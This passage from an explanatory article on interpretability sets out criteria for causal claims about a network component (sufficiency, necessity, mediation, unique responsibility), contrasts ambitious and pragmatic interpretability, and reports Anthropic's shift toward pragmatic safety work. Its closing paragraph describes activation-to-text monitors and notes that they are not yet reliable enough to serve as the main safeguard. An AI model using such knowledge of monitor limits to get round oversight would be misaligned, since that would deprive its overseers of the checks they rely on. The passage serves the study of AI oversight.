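| Necessity | Ablate A with the cheese on the right | False | True |
| Mediation | Move the cheese from left to right, first letting only A respond, then holding only A fixed | True: A alone carries the whole effect | True: holding A fixed blocks the whole effect |
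| Unique responsibility | Show that A is necessary and sufficient, and that no other set of components would do | False | False |

Sufficiency is the easiest claim to defend, but it shows only that intervening on a component can control the output. For example, intervening along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ was enough to change the output, although the network never used that direction. Evidence for necessity is stronger when the behaviour fails after the component's activations are replaced in several ways, including with activations from similar inputs.

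Mediation is better evidence of how the network normally works. The component must change when the feature changes, and this natural change must alter the action. Researchers can support a claim of mediation by swapping whole components between real inputs. If they use trained directions instead, they need further evidence, such as a loss of performance when they ablate those directions.

A decision can rarely be attributed to one component alone. Even in the network that needs both channels, A shares responsibility with B. In 11 of the 28 cases that Yavuz tested exhaustively, no two separate subsets of the 12 neurons could each reverse the preference, but neurons outside the group might still have been able to. Researchers can therefore claim uniqueness only among the components and kinds of explanation they have compared.

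These difficulties affect what the field should aim for. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which seeks a complete understanding of a network's mechanisms, from pragmatic interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved towards the pragmatic aim. In "Interpretability team priorities update", Jack Lindsey explains that it has proved hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and that the team will favour safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months.

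Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made faster progress. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, though it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Such a monitor can be useful without identifying a single responsible component, as long as its descriptions help people catch the behaviour they are worried about.
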